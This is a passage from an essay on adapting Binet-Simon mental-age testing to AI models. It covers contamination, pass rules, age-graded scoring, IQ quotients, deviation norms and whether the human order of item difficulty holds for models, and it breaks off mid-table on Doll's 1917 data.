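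KidGym cannot yet give a model a mental age, because it compared models with students aged 20 to 25. The students found nearly everything easy, so their results do not show at what age a child could do each task. The LEVANTE tasks have an advantage because their norms come from children.

### Digits that stay in the input

Binet's examiner read digits aloud, two a second, and the child repeated them from memory. The hardest item, for fifteen-year-olds, had seven digits. A language model's input includes the conversation so far, so the digits are still available when it answers. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) found that models could repeat as many as 50 digits almost perfectly, while people average seven. Most models could reverse between 11 and 20 digits, compared with five for people.

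Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, argue that such tests measure a model's ability to use its input, not working memory, which holds information no longer in view. They designed tests in which the information never appears in the input. In one, they tell the model to think of a number from 1 to 10 without revealing it, then ask in separate trials whether the number is 1, 2, and so on. If the model chooses a number before hearing the question, its probabilities of answering "yes" to the ten questions must add up to 1, even if its choice varies from trial to trial.

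The researchers asked each question 200 times. For eleven of the seventeen models, the "yes" rates added up to 0.05 or less, so these models answered "no" almost every time. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085 with ten numbers to choose from, close to the correct total of 1. This was probably a coincidence, because its total was 2.18 with three numbers and 0.08 with twenty. All the models dated from 2024 or 2025.

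Shen and colleagues tried to solve the problem by showing the digits on one web page and asking for them on another. The GPT-5.4 agent still got full marks. A model has nowhere to keep digits between steps except in what the software feeds back to it, so some record of the earlier page must have remained available. The model can easily repeat the digits if the software keeps them, but cannot if the software deletes them. The item therefore does not grade a model's memory as it does a child's, though it can still test whether the model can copy or reverse a list.

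### Items the model may have seen before

In one of Binet's adult items, the subject has to say what a folded sheet of paper would look like after someone cut a small triangle from its edge. If a child solved it at the first attempt, the examiner had to ask him whether he already knew the puzzle. Binet and Simon also knew of children who had passed on answers to the test of using three words in a sentence. They advised waiting at least six months before examining a child again, and guarding against coaching by other children.

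Their manual is now online, complete with examples of good and bad answers, so a model may have met both the questions and the marking scheme in training. Asking the model is not much use, because it has no list of its training documents to consult. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested for exposure more directly. They gave 21 models several tasks based on four published questionnaires about personality, values and morals:

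- *Recalling an item.* Given only the questionnaire's name and the item's number, the models produced text whose average similarity to the real item was 0.31. A general description of the trait scored 0.32, so the average is no evidence of recall, though GPT-5 reached 0.56.
- *Filling in a missing word.* With the key word hidden, the models recovered it 39 per cent of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79 per cent of the time.
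- *Naming the trait.* The models scored 0.94 out of 1 at matching items to the traits they measure.
- *Hitting a target score.* Asked for an answer that would earn a particular score, the models missed by 0.45 points on average. Random answers on a five-point scale would miss by 1.73.

The last two results are weaker evidence of exposure than they seem. Someone who has never seen a personality questionnaire can still tell that an item about being reserved concerns extraversion, and can answer accordingly. Recovering an exact word is better evidence, though a good guesser will sometimes get it right.

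For ability tests, a tester can also write new items of the same kind and see whether the model does worse on them. This is easy for digits, since one random series is about as hard as another. It is harder for Binet's absurd sentences, because a new sentence may be easier or harder than the old one, and the tester can find out only by trying it on a new group of children. A tester must therefore choose between old items with known pass rates and new items that the model cannot have seen, or norm the new ones. KidGym generates its scenes at random, and even the easiest level of the basket task has more than 10^14 possible arrangements. This prevents a model from memorizing the answers, but not from training on similar games.

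### One success in three attempts

Binet and Simon passed a child on a digit item if he repeated one series correctly in three attempts. A subject with a 50 per cent chance of success at each attempt, independent of the others, would have a 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 chance of failing all three, and so a 0.875 chance of passing. Some other items, such as the misleading lines, required two successes in three attempts.

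| Chance of success at one attempt | Chance of one or more in three | Chance of two or more in three |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 3% |
| 20% | 49% | 10% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 50% |
| 80% | 99% | 90% |

The lenient rule, which requires only one success in three attempts, allows for a moment's inattention, but it also lets a subject who succeeds at one attempt in five pass about half the time. This does not distort the children's mental ages, because the children who set the norms also had three attempts. But researchers usually report a model's average success over many runs, which is not comparable with the children's pass rate. A model that repeats five digits correctly in half of its runs would pass 87.5 per cent of the time under the children's rule, so it has done better than a group of children half of whom pass.

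The average is still the better figure to record. If the attempts are independent and equally hard, readers can calculate from it the chance of passing under Binet's rule. A single pass is much less informative, since it could come from a model that is always right or from one that is usually wrong. Allowing unlimited retries would be even more misleading, because a model with a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts.

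A reliable average takes many runs. Huang and colleagues found that their estimates fluctuated with fewer than 50 runs and settled after about 150. A hundred runs give the same margin of error as a hundred children. The runs also have to differ. Shen and colleagues set their models to choose the most likely next word every time, so repeating an item would mostly have produced the same answer. Ye and colleagues used the same setting but gave each model 100 different scenes per task and level.

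### ChildAgentEval's age profiles

ChildAgentEval's ten subtests cover four areas. In the three verbal subtests, the agent says what two things have in common, defines words, and explains everyday situations and social rules. In the three visual subtests, it builds patterns from blocks, groups pictures and completes a grid of shapes. In the two memory subtests, it repeats digits and reorders mixed letters and numbers. The two speed subtests are timed exercises with symbols. The agent must click and type its answers in the browser. Numbered labels help it select objects, so that a badly aimed click does not count as bad reasoning.

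The program marks most answers automatically. For open verbal answers, GPT-5.4 suggests a mark, but two human raters, who do not know which model is being tested or its nominal age, set the score at 0, 1 or 2. A third person settles disagreements. Shen and colleagues then use the Wechsler norm tables to convert the marks into scores for each age. The table shows the GPT-5.4 agent's results when the prompt only named an age, converted here to the usual scale with an average of 100.

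| Area | Age 7 | Age 10 | Age 13 | Age 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 180 | 174 | 144 | 137 |
| Memory | 180 | 180 | 171 | 167 |
| Visual reasoning | 70 | 56 | 52 | 52 |
| Speed | 79 | 65 | 52 | 68 |
| Full scale | 131 | 120 | 102 | 103 |

The agent's full-scale score of 102 at a nominal age of thirteen would be ordinary for a child, but none of its four separate scores is within 40 points of the average. The pattern of scores also varies between models. At a nominal age of seven, an agent built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 82 per cent of the marks for grouping pictures, while the GPT-5.4 agent earned 7 per cent.

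These scores are much less trustworthy than they look in the tables. On a normal curve, only about one child in 20 million would score 180, so no norm group could show what such a score means. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the speed scores include delays in the model's servers and software. More seriously, they wrote new items, because the Wechsler items are protected, but used norms from children who had taken the originals. Binet's misleading lines showed that a small change to a task can shift its age level by years. The results are good evidence that the agents' skills are uneven, but not that any agent performs like a child of a particular age.

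### Scores that instructions can move

Shen and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether an agent could imitate a child of a given age, as a tutoring program might need to. Naming the age in the prompt had little effect. The GPT-5.4 agent earned 53 per cent of the available marks when imitating a seven-year-old, then 49, 46 and 52 per cent at the three older ages. The rank correlation between age and score, which is 1 when scores always rise with age and −1 when they always fall, was −0.40.

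The researchers then added explicit constraints. They analysed the speech and writing of children aged 6 to 17 and had GPT-5.4 turn the results into instructions for four age bands. The instructions limited the agent's vocabulary and depth of reasoning, and specified typical mistakes. Other filters restricted what it could retain from earlier pages or made it more easily misled by appearances. With these constraints, the GPT-5.4 agent's scores rose with each age band, from 41 to 42, 49 and 50 per cent, giving a rank correlation of 1.00. The gap between the youngest and oldest bands was still only 9 percentage points.

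Four scores would rise in perfect order with age by chance one time in 24, and the researchers did not repeat the runs. But the effect is probably real, because the totals of the other three proprietary models never fell with age either, and their gaps were 0.12 or 0.13. The two models with downloadable weights had gaps of only 0.05 and 0.04. Much of GPT-5.4's change was in vocabulary, where its marks rose from 47 per cent in the youngest band to 81 per cent in the oldest. It repeated digits perfectly in every band, so even with the constraints it did not have a young child's pattern of abilities.

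Other studies found that giving a model a role can change its score without making it perform as the role requires. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), models told to act as Norwegian fifth-graders scored between 96 and 97 per cent, while real pupils answered 69 per cent of questions correctly. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) found that assigned personas significantly affected performance, with a gap of 4.6 percentage points even for GPT-4, the least affected model. Models given an expert persona did better in that expert's field than models given other expert personas, but no better than models given no persona. In *Cognitive Enhancement* (2026), too much detail about a persona sometimes lowered a small model's score.

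Binet's examiner encouraged children so that their results would reflect their best effort. A model's low score may reflect its instructions rather than a lack of ability. The GPT-5.4 agent earned 93 per cent of the vocabulary marks when told only that it was seven, and 47 per cent under the constraints for ages six to eight. To measure what a model can do, testers should assign it no age or role and ask for its best answers. Shen and colleagues did not test this, since they gave the agent an age in both conditions. Their constrained scores are more useful for judging how well an agent imitates a child, provided the target age and instructions appear with them.

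## Turning passes and failures into a mental age

At the end of an examination, Binet and Simon had a column of plus and minus signs, usually in no tidy order. They compared this with measuring height, where an examiner takes one number and looks up the age at which it is average. A child may fail some tests for his own age and pass others meant for older children, so an examiner of intelligence needs a rule for combining the results. In 1908 Binet and Simon admitted that any rule was arbitrary and that another would give "quite different results". They asked readers to remember this whenever a child of eight was said to have the intelligence of a child of seven or nine.

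### Whole years in 1908

Under the 1908 rule, a child's level was the highest age at which he passed all the tests or all but one. Ernest failed one test at nine and one at ten, so his level was ten. Jean, who was nine, failed two tests at nine and two at ten, so his level was only eight. Binet and Simon thought this too strict, because it ignored everything Jean had passed above eight. They therefore added a year for every five tests a child passed beyond his level. They credited Jean with six, three at each age, which brought him back up to nine. (Their list has six tests at nine, so he should have had four passes there, but the extra one makes no difference.)

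Because credit came in whole years, children with different records could receive the same mental age. The seven-year level had eight tests. A child at level six who passed five of them received a mental age of seven, and so did a child who passed all eight but no tests above that level. René, a seven-year-old, failed one test for his age and passed eight tests for older children. Five of those eight earned him a year and the other three earned nothing, so his mental age was eight. One of the eight was to define things by more than their use, and he passed it by saying that a table is of wood, a horse is of meat and a mother is of flesh.

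Another seven-year-old at the same school failed every test for seven. He passed everything at three and four, and all but one test at five. Binet and Simon calculated his level from two starting points, four and five. His six further passes after four added a year, which brought him to five. He had only two further passes after five, too few to add another year, so he stayed at five. The starting point made no difference here, but it can matter a great deal when a subject's results are less orderly.

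Binet and Simon found two or three children hard to classify. One six-year-old girl failed two of the tests for age four, four of those for age five and five of those for age six, and they could place her only at age three. Her memory was so weak that she could not repeat digits or sentences correctly. They noted that such exceptions usually occurred in abnormal cases.

### Fifths of a year in 1911

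The 1911 version had five tests at nearly every level, which allowed finer credit. Binet's new rule starts from the basal level, where the child passes every test, and adds a fifth of a year for each test he passes beyond it. In Binet's example, an eight-year-old passes all the tests for age six, two for age seven, three for age eight, two for age nine and one for age ten. His eight further passes add 8/5 = 1.6 years, so his mental age is 7.6.

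The table shows the results of both rules for this record and for those of Ernest and Jean, if every level has five tests and the two boys passed every test below level nine and none above level ten.

| Record | 1908 rule | 1911 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ernest: one failure at nine, one at ten | 10 | 9.6 |
| Jean: two failures at nine, two at ten | 9 | 9.2 |
| Binet's eight-year-old | 7 | 7.6 |

The boys are a year apart under the 1908 rule and less than half a year apart under the 1911 rule. The 1911 rule is better, since Jean passed only two fewer tests than Ernest.

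The change of rule also affects where the tests belong. On a scale with a level for every year, average eight-year-olds might pass all the tests at six, 90 per cent at seven, 75 per cent at eight, 50 per cent at nine, 25 per cent at ten and 10 per cent at eleven. Their passes above six add up to two and a half levels, so they score 8.5 on average, half a year too high. If the builder moves every test down a year, so that only half of the children pass the tests for their own age, the same children score 7.5. For the average child's score to match his real age, the pass rate at that age must be between 50 and 75 per cent, a little above 60.

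Binet warned that the fraction did not deserve "absolute confidence", because it changed appreciably from one examination to the next.

### An invented model scores 11.8 or 15.6

Here is an invented record for an AI model on the 1911 list, assuming testers found fair substitutes for the tests that need hands or eyes. The last column gives the mental age under the 1911 rule if the examiner counts credit from the level in that row.

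| Level | Tests passed, out of five | Mental age counted from here |
|---|---|---|
| Six | 5 | 11.8 |
| Seven | 3 | – |
| Eight | 5 | 12.2 |
| Nine | 5 | 12.2 |
| Ten | 3 | – |
| Twelve | 5 | 13.6 |
| Fifteen | 5 | 15.6 |
| Adult | 3 | – |

Binet told examiners to start at the age for which the child passes all the tests, but this model passes all the tests for five different ages. An examiner who works up from the bottom will stop at six, because the model fails tests at seven, and then add 29 further passes, each worth a fifth of a year, which gives 6 + 29/5 = 11.8. An examiner who looks for the highest age fully passed will start at fifteen and add three-fifths of a year, which gives 15.6. Binet's wording allows either choice. The 1908 rule would put the model at fifteen.

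Of the 3.8 years between the two results, 0.8 comes from the model's four failures at seven and ten, each worth a fifth of a year. These failures lower the score only if the examiner starts below them. The other 3.0 years come from the uneven spacing of the levels. The scale has no levels for eleven, thirteen or fourteen, so the ten tests at twelve and fifteen earn only two years of credit, although five years separate the levels for ten and fifteen.

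Ordinary children rarely show such a gap, because their failures do not begin far below the highest level they complete. Binet's eight-year-old passes all the tests for age six but not all the tests for any later age, so both examiners would start at six. A child who fails one test for age nine but passes all five for age ten loses only a fifth of a year if the examiner starts from eight. Larger reversals are very unlikely in children. Suppose that half of the children of each age pass any given test for that age, and that a child's odds of passing a test double every year. An average fifteen-year-old then has odds of 256 to 1 of passing each test for age seven, and a chance of about 1 in 6,700 of failing two or more of the five. A model did not grow up through those ages, so its failures may begin far below the highest level it completes. The next step in building a scale is to test whether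 they do.

### Terman's months

The uneven spacing also distorts the score of a subject who makes no mistakes. If a subject passes every test on the 1911 list and the examiner counts from six, the seven further levels add seven years and the mental age is 13.0, two years below the fifteen-year level the subject has passed.

In his 1916 Stanford Revision of the scale, Terman dealt with this by giving tests different values. Each year from three to ten had six tests, worth two months each. There was no level for eleven, so the eight tests at twelve covered two years and were worth three months each. The six tests at fourteen were worth four months each, the six "average adult" tests five months each, and the six "superior adult" tests six months each. A perfect record gave a mental age of 19 years and 6 months, whatever the starting point.

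The same repair works for the 1911 list. Each test at twelve is now worth two-fifths of a year, and each test at fifteen three-fifths. Treating the adult level as age sixteen keeps its tests at a fifth of a year each. The invented model now scores 14.8 counting from age six and 15.6 counting from age fifteen, while a perfect record scores 16.0 from either. The remaining gap of 0.8 comes from the four early failures. If the model had failed all ten tests at seven and ten, the gap would have been 2.0, and no choice of credits above ten would have closed it.

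In *Condensed Guide for the Stanford Revision of the Binet-Simon Intelligence Tests*, Terman (1920) told examiners to keep testing until they found at least one year level with no failures and one with no successes. The invented model passed at least one test at every year level, so by this standard its examination is incomplete, and the model may be better than either score suggests. After testers have given every test to a subject with such uneven results, the sensible procedure is to count from the level below the earliest failure, weight the tests by the spacing of the levels, and publish the passes at each level beside the total.

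### Dividing by age

A mental age of eight is ordinary at eight and remarkable at five. The German psychologist William Stern wanted a single number that would describe a child's standing and stay about the same as the child grew, and in 1912 he proposed a quotient. Stern, in *The Theory of the Constancy of Intelligence*, gave the formula as

IQ = mental age / chronological age

Binet's eight-year-old, with a mental age of 7.6, has a quotient of 0.95. American psychologists, including Terman, multiplied the quotient by 100, which gives this child an IQ of 95. A lag of one year lowers the quotient more in a younger child. A three-year-old with a mental age of two has an IQ of 67, while a ten-year-old with a mental age of nine has an IQ of 90.

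Stern also reported how much the number changed when American psychologists retested the same children. Half of the results changed by more than five points, and about one in twenty changed by fifteen or more. At age eight, five points are 0.4 years of mental age, or two tests on Binet's 1911 list, so Binet was right to distrust the figure after the decimal point.

Neither version of the quotient can be calculated for an AI model, because a model has no birth date. A tester could use the release date instead, but a model released three months ago with a mental age of twelve would then have an IQ of 4,800. Alternatively, the tester could assign the model an age. The table shows what the invented model's quotient would be at each of the four ages that Shen and colleagues used.

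| Age assigned | IQ if the mental age is 11.8 | IQ if the mental age is 15.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 169 | 223 |
| 10 | 118 | 156 |
| 13 | 91 | 120 |
| 16 | 74 | 98 |

The same set of answers can yield a quotient anywhere from 74 to 223, depending on two choices unrelated to the answers. Stern designed the quotient for growing children, whose level has to be compared with the time they have had to reach it. A released model stays at the level it had when its developer stopped training it, so it has no rate of growth, though it does have a mental age if the order of the tests suits it.

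### Years of unequal size

Even without the division, a mental age is measured in years, and a developer who finds that one model scores a year above its predecessor will want to know how large that difference is. Stern thought this could not be known in general. The psychologist W. Peters had pointed out that the builders of a scale move tests between levels until the average child of each age scores exactly that age. A graph of average mental age against real age must then be a straight line, however unevenly children actually develop. Stern agreed. He called treating the steps as equally large "merely a methodical device", and thought it meaningless to say that the step from ten to eleven was psychologically smaller than, larger than, or equal to the step from six to seven.

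Peters and Stern disagreed about whether development slows down. Peters held that it does, and the evidence was that older children improve less each year on one kind of task, such as filling in missing elements. Stern replied that they improve less because the task has become too easy for them. Older children also start doing things that younger children cannot do at all, such as understanding abstract ideas, and no single task measures that.

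Binet's own list shows how much the answer depends on the task. A child repeats two digits at age three, three at four, five at eight and seven at fifteen. Each additional digit takes one year at first, then two years, then three and a half. Measured in digits, a model whose mental age rises from three to four gains far more than one whose mental age rises from fourteen to fifteen. Digits aren't a natural unit of intelligence either, so the comparison does not show which step is larger. But it is a good reason not to treat the difference between two models' mental ages as an amount of progress.

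### Where the years run out

Average scores on these tests stop rising somewhere in the teens, so Terman counted anyone over sixteen as sixteen when he worked out an IQ. He conceded that, according to some army data, he should have chosen a lower age, but he kept sixteen until someone had tested a more representative group of adults. An adult with a mental age of twelve has an IQ of 75 if the divisor is sixteen and 86 if it is fourteen. Dividing by sixteen also capped adult IQs at 122, because the highest possible mental age was 19 years and 6 months.

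In *The Mental Age Concept* (1926), the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone argued that the plateau made adult mental age incoherent. If forty-year-olds and sixteen-year-olds have the same average score, then a subject with that score has a mental age of sixteen, forty, and every age in between. A tester can keep the term by using the lowest of these ages, but then nobody can have a mental age above the age at which the average stops rising. Terman's 19 years and 6 months is a sum of credits, since people of that age do not average a perfect record.

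Thurstone also recalled a dispute about the American army's tests, from which some people had concluded that the average adult had a mental age of twelve or thirteen. The journalist Walter Lippmann had called this absurd. The army had tested a great many adults, so its results were at least as good a standard for adults as a few hundred examinations of schoolchildren. If the average recruit scored no higher than the norm for thirteen, the natural conclusion was that the norms were flawed, or that average scores stop rising at about thirteen.

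The plateau is a different problem from the ceiling that Binet and Simon admitted in their 1908 scale, which had no tests harder than those for age thirteen. Kuhlmann found that in practice the original scale gave no reliable mental age much above ten, partly because it had too few hard tests and partly because its scoring method broke down near the top. He added harder tests, scored the top level differently, and extended the scale up to a single level for ages thirteen to fifteen.

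Adding harder tests cannot extend the scale past the age at which average performance stops rising. A builder places a test at the age when most people can pass it, and a problem that only one adult in a hundred can solve has no such age. This limits an age-graded scale for AI more severely than it limited Binet's, because Binet was mainly interested in children who were behind. Two models that pass everything an average adult can do will both score at the top of the scale, even if one is far more capable. The builder can still rank models on harder tasks, but must grade those tasks by something other than age.

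### Two meanings of "the level of a twelve-year-old"

A tester can avoid Binet's choice of starting point by adding up all the passes and looking up the matching age in a table of children's results. Thurstone showed that even this is ambiguous, because people use "mental age" to mean either the age at which the subject's score is average or the average age of the people who get that score. Most testers meant the first, but Thurstone found the usage inconsistent and suspected that some investigators had not noticed the difference.

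An invented group of children shows the size of the problem. Their average age is 10, with a standard deviation of 2 years. Their average score is 50, with a standard deviation of 10, and the correlation between age and score is 0.8. The average score at each age is

score = 50 + 0.8 × (10/2) × (age − 10) = 50 + 4 × (age − 10)

The average age for each score is

age = 10 + 0.8 × (2/10) × (score − 50) = 10 + 0.16 × (score − 50)

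The two formulas give different mental ages for a score of 58. In the first, twelve-year-olds average 58, so the mental age is 12. In the second, children who score 58 are on average 10 + 0.16 × 8 = 11.28 years old, so the mental age is 11.3. Both averages are correct for the same group of children. They differ because the group has many more ten- and eleven-year-olds than thirteen- and fourteen-year-olds, so the children who score 58 include many younger ones who did well for their age and fewer older ones who did badly. The two results would agree at every score only if age and score were perfectly correlated.

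The average age of children who get a particular score also depends on which children the researchers tested. If they had tested an older group, with an average age of 14 but the same growth and spread, twelve-year-olds would still average 58. But the children who scored 58 would have an average age of 12.7 instead of 11.3, because most of the group would be older than twelve.

Thurstone noted an awkwardness in the usual definition. In ordinary statistics, one estimates an unknown quantity from a known one. An examiner who knows a child's score but not the child's age should estimate the age using the average age for that score. But examiners nearly always know the child's age already and want to know what score to expect at that age.

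A report on a model should give the age at which the model's score is average. This age at least compares the model with a known group of children, and it does not change when researchers recruit more older or younger ones. The average age of children with the model's score is useful for guessing a child's age, but a model has no age to guess. The report should also explain which number it uses, because many readers who see that a model is "at the level of a twelve-year-old" will otherwise think that children who do as well as the model are typically twelve.

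### Deviation scores and whom to compare a model with

Thurstone wanted to drop both mental age and the quotient, and to compare each person directly with others of the same age. In one of his examples, an eight-year-old scores at the 70th percentile for eight-year-olds. If the same score is at the 50th percentile for ten-year-olds, a tester can still tell the parents that their child is as bright as an average ten-year-old. For statistical work, he suggested counting standard deviations above or below the average. The method also works for adults, because a tester can compare them with other adults.

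Intelligence tests now work this way, as the Wechsler scales do. A deviation IQ is

IQ = 100 + 15 × (score − average for the age) / standard deviation for the age

The invented group shows why the deviation IQ replaced the quotient. Its scores rise by 4 points a year, and the standard deviation within any one age is 6. A child who scores two years ahead is 8 points above the average for their age, which gives a deviation IQ of 120 at every age. The child's old quotient would fall from 133 at six to 120 at ten and 114 at fourteen, although their standing among children of the same age had not changed.

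The example assumes that the spread is the same at every age. In *The Unit of Measurement in Education Scales*, Thurstone objected to a similar unit, based on the range of the middle half of a group, because its size changes with age. A deviation score is therefore useful for reporting where someone stands in a group but, like the year, is a poor measure of growth from one age to the next.

It is difficult to decide which group to compare an AI model with. If the group is children of one age, the tester must again assign the age, which can change the score far more than the answers do, as it did for Shen and colleagues' GPT-5.4 agent. Comparing the model with adults would remove that choice. Testers would need a representative sample of adults tested on the same items under the same conditions. They could then report, for example, that a model solved more items than 70 per cent of adults.

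Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, object to reading any such score as a measure of the model's intelligence. They compare it to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but nobody would conclude from a zero that the robot was dead. Their argument rests on a standard model of test scores, in which the score on item *i* is

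X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

Here ξ is the trait the test is supposed to measure, such as intelligence, and λ_i is how strongly the item reflects it. α_i is the item's baseline and ε_i is noise. Psychologists estimate these values from a human sample. To compare two groups, they need *measurement invariance*, which means subjects with the same amount of the trait have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. If an item reflects reasoning in people but something else in a model, equal totals do not imply equal amounts of the trait.

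This is a sound objection to calling the invented model as intelligent as a fifteen-year-old. It has less force against the report that a model solved more items than most adults, which is true or false whatever the items measure. Sühr and colleagues themselves accept that such comparisons can be informative about what models can do. But without measurement invariance, the tester has no grounds for generalising beyond the items and expecting the model to do what a person with the same score could do.

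The remaining candidates for a norm group are other models, and Sühr and colleagues count more than 4,500 on one public leaderboard. But a child's age group is a fixed population from which researchers can draw a sample, whereas a leaderboard contains whatever people chose to submit. If a hundred developers each submit a slightly altered copy of one model, every model that beats it outranks a hundred more entries. New models also keep arriving, so a model's percentile can fall even if the model stays the same. A model ahead of 90 per cent of 4,500 others would be ahead of only 45 per cent after 4,500 better ones joined.

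The choice of questions would affect the ranking too. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. In a simple average, law counts nearly six times as much as chemistry, although there is no reason to think law is a better sign of general ability. Binet's scale has the same weakness, since a child's total depends on how many memory and reasoning tests each level happens to contain.

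A tester who wanted deviation scores for models would therefore have to fix a list of models, test them all the same way, and keep that list as the standard even after better models appeared. The scores would be well defined, but they would lack the main attraction of Binet's unit. Most people have some idea of what an eight-year-old can do, but very few know what to expect of the median model on a list.

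## Checking whether the human order of difficulty holds for the system

Two children with a mental age of eight may not pass exactly the same tests, but both usually pass most of the tests below that level and fail most of those well above it. A mental age is a useful summary only because of this regularity. *Binet's Error*, an article on the nature of intelligence, says that an item's difficulty has to be "systematic, not whimsical", or nobody could measure intelligence at all. But difficulty can be systematic within each of two groups and still differ between them. A tester who wants to give a model a mental age must therefore check that roughly the same things are hard for the model as for the norm group.

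### Binet's check on 70 children

Binet and Simon's 1908 rule allowed one failure at each level. Using this rule, they looked for children who failed one level but passed a higher one. They thought this could happen because the intellectual faculties are partly independent, but they found no cases in the records of 70 children and concluded that it must be very rare.

The result is less conclusive than it sounds. If 4 per cent of children had such records, a sample of 70 would contain none about one time in seventeen. A bigger problem is that Binet usually skipped the easier tests unless a child failed the harder ones. If he and Simon examined these 70 children in the same way, they had little chance of finding a child who could do the tests for age nine but not those for age six.

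The invented model from the scoring section took every test, so the check is easy to apply. It passed only three of the five tests at seven, so it missed that level, but it reached eight and nine. It also missed ten but reached twelve and fifteen. It therefore missed two levels below its highest, while none of the 70 children missed any below theirs. Before trusting this result, a tester should repeat the failed tests many times, in case the model failed them by chance. If the failures at seven and ten persist, the model does not follow the children's order, and neither 11.8 nor 15.6 is a good summary of what it can do.

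Comparing whole levels cannot reveal a single misplaced test, because a child can fail one test and still reach the level. Ordering five weights was one such test in Binet and Simon's scale. Some children passed it well before the expected age and others failed it well after, so Binet and Simon concluded that it drew on "a faculty independent of the whole". By contrast, no child passed the harder comprehension questions early. Binet and Simon explained that even a very intelligent child had not yet learned some of the words. A language model has learned them, so these questions may be no harder for it than the easy ones.

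### Guttman's coefficient of reproducibility

The sociologist Louis Guttman worked with single items instead of levels. On a perfect Guttman scale, anyone who passes an item also passes every easier one, so a tester can work out all of a person's answers from the total. The coefficient of reproducibility is the share of answers that the tester would get right in this way:

reproducibility = 1 − errors / responses

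An error is a failure where the total score predicts a pass, or the reverse. In CSUN's teaching handout *Example of a Guttman Scale Analysis*, ten people answer five questions each and five of the 50 answers are errors, so the coefficient of reproducibility is 1 − 5/50 = 0.90, which is the usual minimum for an acceptable scale.

The table compares the invented model with the eight-year-old from Binet's scoring example. It covers the 40 tests from the six-year level to the adult level and assumes the child would fail every test above the ten-year level.

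| | Eight-year-old | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 13 | 34 |
| Errors | 6 | 8 |
| Reproducibility | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Errors expected at random | 17.6 | 10.2 |
| Scalability | 0.66 | 0.22 |

With 34 passes, the model should fail only the six hardest tests. It passes four of those six and fails four easier ones, which makes eight errors. Its reproducibility is still close to the child's because a subject with only six failures can make at most twelve errors, so its coefficient could not fall below 0.70.

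A fairer measure compares the errors with the number we would expect if the same passes fell at random among the tests. For one subject, that number is

expected errors = 2 × passes × failures / tests

One version of the coefficient of scalability is 1 − errors / expected errors, and the usual minimum acceptable value is 0.60. The child's coefficient is above this minimum and the model's is far below it.

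The result also depends on how the tester counts errors. Guttman arranged the rows and columns of his tables to make the errors as few as possible. If a tester minimizes errors here by predicting that the model will fail only the two adult tests it failed, the four early failures are the only errors. The model's reproducibility then rises to 0.90 while the child's stays at 0.85, so the model seems to follow the children's order better than a child does.

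Linacre (2000), in *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data*, simulated answers that fitted the Rasch model and found a similar weakness. Reproducibility depended on how widely the people varied in ability and the items in difficulty, and hardly at all on the number of either. Linacre concluded that such coefficients are of little use for judging the quality of data. The coefficients can still give an early warning about an AI model if the tester reports the expected errors beside the actual ones.

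### Correlating two orders of difficulty

With a large set of items, a tester can rank them by difficulty for children and again for models, and correlate the rankings. If no items tie, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. For the six tests compared earlier in Paris and California, Binet's 1911 ages and Terman's ages give exactly the same order, so ρ is 1. Yet Terman placed three of the tests two years younger and one of them two years older. The correlation therefore checks the order of the tests but not the ages attached to them.

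Most of the evidence on AI models comes from exam questions, because examiners know how many students answered each one correctly. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) compared 18 models with students on about a thousand multiple-choice questions. It correlated the probability that a model gave to the right answer with the share of students who chose it. The correlations were strongest, from 0.32 to 0.56, for the easiest group of reading questions for learners of English. For some models, the correlation was negative on some fourth-grade history questions, which means they tended to give the right answer a higher probability on questions that pupils found harder. An item response model fitted to pupils predicted their pass rates almost perfectly, so noise in the pupils' results does not explain this.

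In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used more capable models, including GPT-5, and questions from medical, English and mathematics exams. They treated more than twenty models as a class of students and used the Rasch model to calculate how hard each question was for that class. They also asked the models to predict how hard real students would find the questions. These predictions correlated with the real difficulties at only 0.28 on average, and the difficulties calculated from the models' own answers matched the real ones even less. The models often easily answered questions that students found hard.

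Models share an order of difficulty. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, calculated Rasch difficulties for six sets of questions, each from the published results of more than 4,000 models. The accuracy of a newer family of models, not used in the calculation, also fell steadily from the easiest tenth of the questions to the hardest. But this order had little or no relation to most human indicators of difficulty, such as a question's school grade. Longer answers went with harder questions in one set of mathematics problems (a correlation of 0.56) but with easier ones in a set covering many subjects (−0.28). School grade and answer length are only rough signs of what people find hard, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison with people's actual pass rates.

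Two other comparisons found somewhat more agreement. In *RIDE* (2025), human difficulty ratings for mathematics problems correlated at −0.52 with models' average accuracy, so models tended to do worse on the problems people rated as harder. In *HUME* (2025), people's and models' scores correlated at 0.52 across 19 combinations of a text task and a language.

A correlation of about 0.5 is well above chance but too low for an age scale. If difficulties follow a normal distribution, two items picked at random will be in the same order for people and for models only about two times in three. So a tester who sees a model pass the item that people find harder has little reason to assume it would also pass the easier one.

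### Doll's warning from 1917

A correlation sums up a whole set of items and does not show which ones are out of place. *A Brief Binet-Simon Scale* (Doll, 1917) examines the tests one by one. Doll compared 88 ordinary schoolchildren in Vineland, New Jersey, with 189 residents of the Training School there, an institution for people whom doctors then called "feebleminded". Both groups had mental ages from five to ten, but the residents' average real age was about twenty. Everyone had taken the tests for every age level, so Doll could see failures on easy tests that Binet's shorter examinations would have missed.

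The table shows the percentage who passed two of the tests. At mental ages nine and ten, everyone passed both.

| Mental age | Days of the week: schoolchildren | Days of the week: residents | Counting 13 pennies: schoolchildren | Counting 13 pennies: residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 13 | 44 | 19 |
| 6 | 14 | 49 | 93 | 57 |
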